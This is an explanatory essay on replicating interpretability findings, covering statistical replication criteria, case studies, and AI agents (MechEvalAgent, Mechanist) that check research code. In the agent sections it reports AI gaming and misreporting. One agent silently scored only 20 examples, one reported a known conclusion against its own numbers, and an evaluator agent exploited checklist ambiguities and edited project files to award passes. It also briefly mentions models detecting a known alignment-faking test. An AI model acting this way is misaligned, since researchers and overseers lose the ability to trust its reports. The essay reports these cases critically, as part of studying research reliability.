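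| Repeat the test on the same model | Prompts or other data | A chance result, selective reporting, or an effect limited to the original kind of prompt |
| Test the claim in another model | The model, and usually the code | Any of the above, or a real effect that differs between models |

Rerunning a paper's original code is a reproduction. A successful reproduction proves little, because a bug in the code gives the same wrong number every time. Writing new code from the paper's description is a better check because the second team has to make every decision again, so it is more likely to notice a bug or a poor design choice.

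Failure to replicate a finding in another model does not necessarily count against a claim about GPT-2 small alone, but it gives a meta-analyst evidence about how much the effect varies between models (τ).

### Why "significant again" is a poor criterion

Many replication projects count a replication as successful whenever the new result is statistically significant. In *How can we make sound replication decisions* (2025), Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues note that the well-known replication of 100 psychology studies used this definition. It can count failed replications as successes and successful ones as failures.

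Suppose a patching study finds an effect of 0.40 logits with a standard error of 0.15. One team repeats it and gets 0.25 with the same standard error, which is not statistically significant. Another team uses far more prompts and gets a significant effect of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01. By the usual criterion of significance, the first replication failed and the second succeeded, although 0.25 is close to the original estimate and 0.03 is less than a tenth of it. Counting a much smaller effect as a successful replication is the bigger danger in interpretability research, because prompts are easy to produce and almost any effect becomes significant with enough of them.

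It is better to ask whether the new estimate falls in the range that the original one implies:

expected range = original estimate ± 1.96 × √[SE²(original) + SE²(new)]

For the first team, the range runs from −0.02 to 0.82, so 0.25 is unremarkable. For the second, it runs from 0.11 to 0.69, which excludes 0.03. If the second team used a different model, the analyst should add 2τ² under the square root, because each model has its own true effect. With a τ of 0.10, the range widens to roughly 0 to 0.80, which just includes 0.03.

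The calculation also shows when an original study is too imprecise to be refuted. The first team's range includes zero, so even finding no effect would not have contradicted the original estimate.

### Choosing between two models of Airbnb prices

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether two earlier user studies would generalise. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two models using explanations of the models' predictions. In the second, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a model's output more easily when the model used fewer features.

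In the new experiment, 796 participants recruited online each made ten choices between two models of Airbnb prices. For each choice, they saw bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model and had to say which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and both were tested on New York listings. The charts came from ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of linear model), from SHAP (an attribution method based on Shapley values), or from random numbers, as a placebo. Some participants saw models of "dense" data, with 19 numerical features, and others saw models of "sparse" data, which added eight features, most of them categories coded as zeros and ones.

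| Explanation | Right answers, dense data | Right answers, sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Dinu and colleagues report that ridge regression, the simplest explainer, did best all else equal, and they take this as support for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In the raw scores, however, ridge does best only on dense data and is worst overall. Their statistical model includes an interaction between explainer and data, so its main estimate for ridge probably applies only to dense data.

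The placebo was essential for measuring SHAP's effect. On sparse data, people who saw meaningless charts were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they picked the model with the lower displayed error, which was correct in six of the ten sparse comparisons. SHAP added 9 points over the placebo on sparse data, but would appear to add almost 20 if compared with a 50 per cent guess.

The number of features had no detectable effect, with an estimate of 0.02 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If the estimate is the change in log-odds for each extra feature, the interval still allows a large effect, since going from one feature to 19 could change a success rate of 50 per cent to anything from 37 to 75 per cent. The two studies also measured different outcomes, since judging which model is more accurate is not the same as predicting what a model will say. Dinu and colleagues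 acknowledge that their result does not challenge the earlier experiment, but they question whether that experiment's outcome is a good measure of interpretability.

### Emotion vectors and introspection

Researchers have tried several times to replicate two findings by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The first concerns emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. The main direction of variation among these vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on Claude, but they can test the claim in open models.

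van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, did this in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. The claim held, and the effect sizes are close. If each correlation came from 100 emotions, sampling error alone could easily explain the gaps. These are the best values from all the layers, though, so they are probably a little high, and the models differed in where the pattern appeared. In Gemma, valence was strongly encoded in early layers and collapsed towards the later ones. A synthesis could pool the peak correlations but not a correlation at a fixed depth.

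The original study also claimed that the vectors influence behaviour. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a post on a personal website, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with code written by an AI agent, because the original code was not available. It reports that nine of 11 criteria were met but that steering worked in the wrong direction. It does not name the other failure. A tally of criteria is a poor summary because it can look like a success even when, as here, the criterion that tests causation fails. The post is still only weak evidence against the causal claim, since a sign error in the new code could produce the same result.

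The second finding is that Claude can sometimes introspect. Researchers add a steering vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy*, which re-examines the claim in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength.

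*Introspection or confusion* reports that the effect is easy to reproduce in small open models, but attributes it to noise from the steering. Steering may confuse a model into saying yes to many questions, including the one about injected thoughts. The model may also name the right concept because the vector makes it more likely to talk about that concept, such as oceans. Larger open models detect injections too, but apparently without any access to what was injected. So the measurement replicated in these models, but the interpretation did not. The interpretation could still be true of Claude, but showing that would require controls, such as asking the steered model unrelated questions whose right answer is no.

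A meta-analysis of detection rates would miss this problem, however precise its pooled estimate.

### The first organised replications

Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that produces open-source replications of AI safety and interpretability papers. A project in its summer fellowship reproduced all three main claims of a paper by Stevinson and colleagues on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network fail. Stevinson and colleagues attribute these failures to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

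The group also reruns older experiments on new models, and found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still hold for models such as GPT-5.5. That work concerns outputs rather than internals, but in both kinds of study the new model may have been trained on the original paper. Models apparently now respond with suspicion to a well-known scenario for testing whether they fake obedience, because the scenario is in their training data. A replication that reuses the published prompts may therefore get a different result even if the underlying tendency has not changed. New prompts with the same structure would avoid this problem, but the replication would be less exact.

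### What MechEvalAgent found in 30 projects

Checking code is slow, so some researchers use AI agents to do it. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which runs on the coding agent Claude Code. It reads a project's plan and code, runs the code, and goes through a checklist. To test reproducibility, a new session of the same model repeats the experiment without seeing the report, and another agent compares the results.

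Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating known results and half by exploring open questions. The other ten were repositories published by human researchers, including those for universal neurons and function vectors. More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results.

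These rates don't mean that 90 per cent of the findings were irreproducible. The reproducibility checklist has about ten items, including whether any code is redundant, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. If each item had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each run, 79 per cent of flawless projects would fail at least one item. Human reviewers agreed with the agent on redundancy in only 30 to 40 per cent of projects. The average pass rate per item, which is a better measure, was 79 per cent for the human projects and about 75 per cent for the others.

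The most important failure for a meta-analyst was the lack of uncertainty measures. None of the 20 agent-made projects passed the item that asks for error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and four of the ten human projects also failed it. A meta-analyst cannot weight such results without going back to the raw data.

In one case, an agent had replicated a study of how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66 between the logits of its circuit and those of the full model. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, a difference of more than 8 per cent, in all three runs. MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset as instructed, but the agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so, which the human reviewer missed.

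The undisclosed shortcut is a fault, but the two numbers do not necessarily conflict. If the correlation was calculated across examples, a sample of 20 gives a 95 per cent interval from 0.31 to 0.85, which easily includes 0.72. MechEvalAgent's rule allows a deviation of 5 per cent whatever the sample size. That limit is reasonable for rerunning the same code on the same data, where the numbers should nearly match, but not for comparing a sample of 20 with the full dataset.

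Other failures were more serious. One agent concluded that its circuit for indirect objects "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another claimed to have found an important circuit, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. One human project lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, and another included a notebook that would not open.

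Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same projects using the same checklists, with one reviewer per project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80 per cent of items. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, or showed it only the report, agreement fell to about 45 per cent.

The reviewers found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and flagged 51 others. If every failure they reported was real and their misses were unrelated, the overlap would imply a total of about 153 failures, including about 15 that neither found. If people and agents tend to overlook the same things, the true total is higher.

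MechEvalAgent's tests of generalisation are much weaker. The agent could try up to three alternative models or datasets, and a finding passed if it held in at least one example. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass does not show that a result transfers. A pass also can't be used to estimate τ.

### Testing 16 claims without the papers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave their research agent a harder job. They took one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers and asked the agent to design and run its own test without access to the paper or its code. Three human experts scored the experiments:

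- 87.2 per cent for the use of data
- 83.3 per cent for experimental design
- 92.2 per cent for execution
- 86.5 per cent for analysis of the results.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, also judged the experiments. All the judges ranked Mechanist above Claude Code and an older system, AI Scientist. The experts scored Mechanist about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, partly because it chose methods more carefully, such as tuning steering strength on held-out data while Claude Code used a fixed strength. Mechanist scored lower in some areas, such as safety, at 67.4 per cent.

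The 87 per cent figure reflects how reliable the experiments were, not the share of claims that held, since a sound experiment can refute a claim. However, the rubric treats confirmation and refutation slightly differently, because an agent has to give a plausible reason only if its results differ from the original paper's. A meta-analyst would want to see the 16 effect sizes alongside the original ones.

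### Whether agents are independent replicators

Independence matters little when an agent reruns code, because a problem such as a missing file affects everyone who tries to run it. It matters more when an agent designs an experiment or interprets a result, because the agent's errors may resemble those of other agents or of the original researchers.

The agent may have already learned the answer in training, since language models are trained on published papers and withholding a paper later does not undo that. Bai and colleagues suspect this happened in the indirect-object case, because the agent reported the well-known conclusion despite its own numbers. Mechanist also has a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, which it uses partly to design experiments. Even if the database leaves out the 16 target papers, it may contain others that cite or repeat their claims.

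Agents also share methods. Mechanist chooses from a library of 32 techniques with ready-made code, so any bug or questionable default in the library would affect every experiment that uses it. Judges may have blind spots similar to those of the agents they evaluate, as when one Claude model evaluates the work of another. Bai and colleagues observed that their evaluator tended to avoid giving negative feedback and sometimes exploited ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass. In early runs, it edited a project's files to justify a pass.

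Under the formula for correlated effects, if five agents test a claim and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is only as precise as that of about 1.5 independent replications. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Researchers could estimate the bias towards published answers by giving agents a mixture of genuine and altered claims, some with the direction of the effect reversed, and counting how many altered claims they confirm. Until someone does this, meta-analysts should treat replications by agents with the same underlying model as one cluster, as they would treat several effects from one network.

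### Why replications are rare

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding document of a planned replication team, says that nobody had tried to check empirical safety papers systematically. Researchers seem to agree that some of the work is poor but to disagree about which.

In online discussions, researchers mostly blame the shortage of replications on low status and lack of time. Understanding and reimplementing another team's experiment can take weeks, and the result is often a forum comment or a social media post. One researcher repeated a prominent experiment with some of the training examples removed, got the same behaviour, and reported it only in a comment. Researchers synthesising the evidence rarely see such results. Completed replications often serve another purpose, such as building a software library or a tutorial.

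Lan and colleagues make a similar point about deadlines and careers. Researchers gain little prestige from checking a small part of someone else's paper, whereas publishing a new one helps them get a job.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that citations don't correct this. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises a 2021 paper by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, who compared citations of studies that had and had not replicated in three projects. These were the 2015 psychology project, one in economics, where 61 per cent of findings replicated, and one covering general science journals, where 62 per cent did. Across the three, the papers that failed to replicate attracted more citations. Surprising findings probably attract more citations and are also less likely to be true, so this doesn't show that readers prefer false results. But it does suggest that authors lose little when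 a finding fails, and so have little reason to check it first.

### Continuous reviewing on a shared platform

The proposal by Lan and colleagues is meant to give this scattered work a home. It has three parts.

The first is a public platform that supplements peer review. Researchers could post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments at any time, link them to the original paper, and continue work that others had abandoned. The platform would record who contributed what, so people could build a public portfolio of reviews and replications, as programmers do with code. Reviewers could choose to stay anonymous. Existing models include OpenReview, which hosts public peer reviews, and LessWrong, a forum where researchers already discuss interpretability papers.

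The second part turns experience on the platform into guidelines. Suppose several discussions show that a certain test exposes false circuits. Someone could propose a guideline to use that test, and others would argue for or against it with supporting experiments. The guideline would stay open to revision.

The third part would track the evidence behind each claim by linking the claim to the particular plot or experiment it depends on, rather than to a whole paper as a citation does. If a later study showed that a corrupted prompt was badly chosen, the system would flag every claim that relied on it and alert anyone following those claims. AI agents would help trace the links. Lan and colleagues also suggest calculating a probability for each claim, based on the strength of its support, to guide human judgment. A meta-analyst could use the links to discover that five apparently separate findings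 rest on one experiment. The probabilities are more doubtful, because someone would have to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and a precise number could hide that choice.

Besides the genomics standard MIAME, Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a framework for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and High Integrity C++, a set of programming rules for safety-critical systems such as cars and aircraft. These precedents support guidelines more than they support a voluntary platform. MIAME spread because journals required it. Lan and colleagues admit that their platform would need active users and that they have not yet recruited them.

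They also warn against treating guidelines as a checklist for correctness. Passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to set minimum requirements and to be only one part of an evaluation. Under MechEvalAgent, for example, a project can pass every item and still have a poor research question, or fail because it repeats a block of code.

### Would standards come too early?

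Interpretability researchers still disagree about basic measures such as faithfulness, so a standard could lock in a mistake. A rule written in 2023 might well have required interventions like those in the coset study of group networks, which later proved to be weak tests. Formal rules could also discourage unusual methods, and reviewers might reject good papers for breaking the rules.

Lan and colleagues accept that a young field benefits from freedom and that what counts as good practice is still unclear. But they argue that researchers now have enough experience to begin, that the rules can be minimal, and that a living document can change faster than official editions of a standard. They also say nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it.

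The reply is convincing for rules about reporting. Readers will need to know which measure of faithfulness a paper used, on which prompts and with what standard error, whichever measure turns out to be best. The reply is less convincing for rules about which method to use, because a living document can correct a mistaken rule only if someone notices the mistake. Journals and conferences could therefore require complete reporting now and leave the choice of method to researchers for some time.

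### People, compute, venues and credit

Some of this work is inexpensive. Second Look Research expects that one part-time student could rerun its completed replications on each new model for up to $5,000 per paper, with a more experienced colleague checking the write-up. The first replication of a paper costs more because code may be missing or may not match the published experiment. The group also found that writing up a result can take longer than the engineering.

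Bai and colleagues' reviewers took an average of 3.35 hours to check each human-written repository. At that rate, checking 300 papers would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. These checks would find broken code and unsupported conclusions, but they would not test the claims on new data. Replicating findings about large models takes much more computing power, and if the models are closed, their developers would have to run outside researchers' tests or give those researchers secure access.

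Venues would have to judge replications by their design, as they do with registered reports. Otherwise, reviewers will find confirmations dull and failures suspicious. Conferences could run an automated check before accepting a paper, have a person review each reported failure, and give replication reports their own track. Employers and funders would also have to give credit for careful replications when they hire or award grants.

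### Choosing what to replicate

Researchers can't replicate every result, and some think they shouldn't try. Davis-Stober and colleagues contrast two deliberately exaggerated attitudes. People who see the literature as a "Book of Truths" want every result checked, and corrected or retracted if it fails. Those who see it as a "Book of Conversations" expect many claims to be wrong and would rather spend the money on new experiments. Davis-Stober and colleagues also cite Shiffrin and colleagues, who argue that a field making good progress will produce many results that don't replicate.

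Most interpretability papers can reasonably be treated as contributions to an ongoing scientific discussion. The case for replication is much stronger when a mistake could cause harm, and Davis-Stober and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that billions of people will receive. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a finding that a developer uses to argue that a model is safe to release. Such a finding may deserve replication even if it has only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, while a far less certain claim about a toy network may not, unless many other studies build on it.

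The purpose of a replication project also determines how to select papers. Transparent Replications samples at random, so its results can show how reliable recent papers in top psychology journals are in general. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, chooses recent studies that seem well designed and at least somewhat surprising. Readers learn more about the findings they are likely to wonder about, but the success rate can't be generalized to the rest of the field. A team that picks interpretability papers because they look suspicious will have the same problem.

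A random sample of papers has to be fairly large to give a useful estimate of the replication rate. If 12 of 20 papers replicated, the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. A small team would therefore learn more by choosing a few important claims, testing each one in several model families, and publishing the effect sizes and standard errors whether or not the claim holds.
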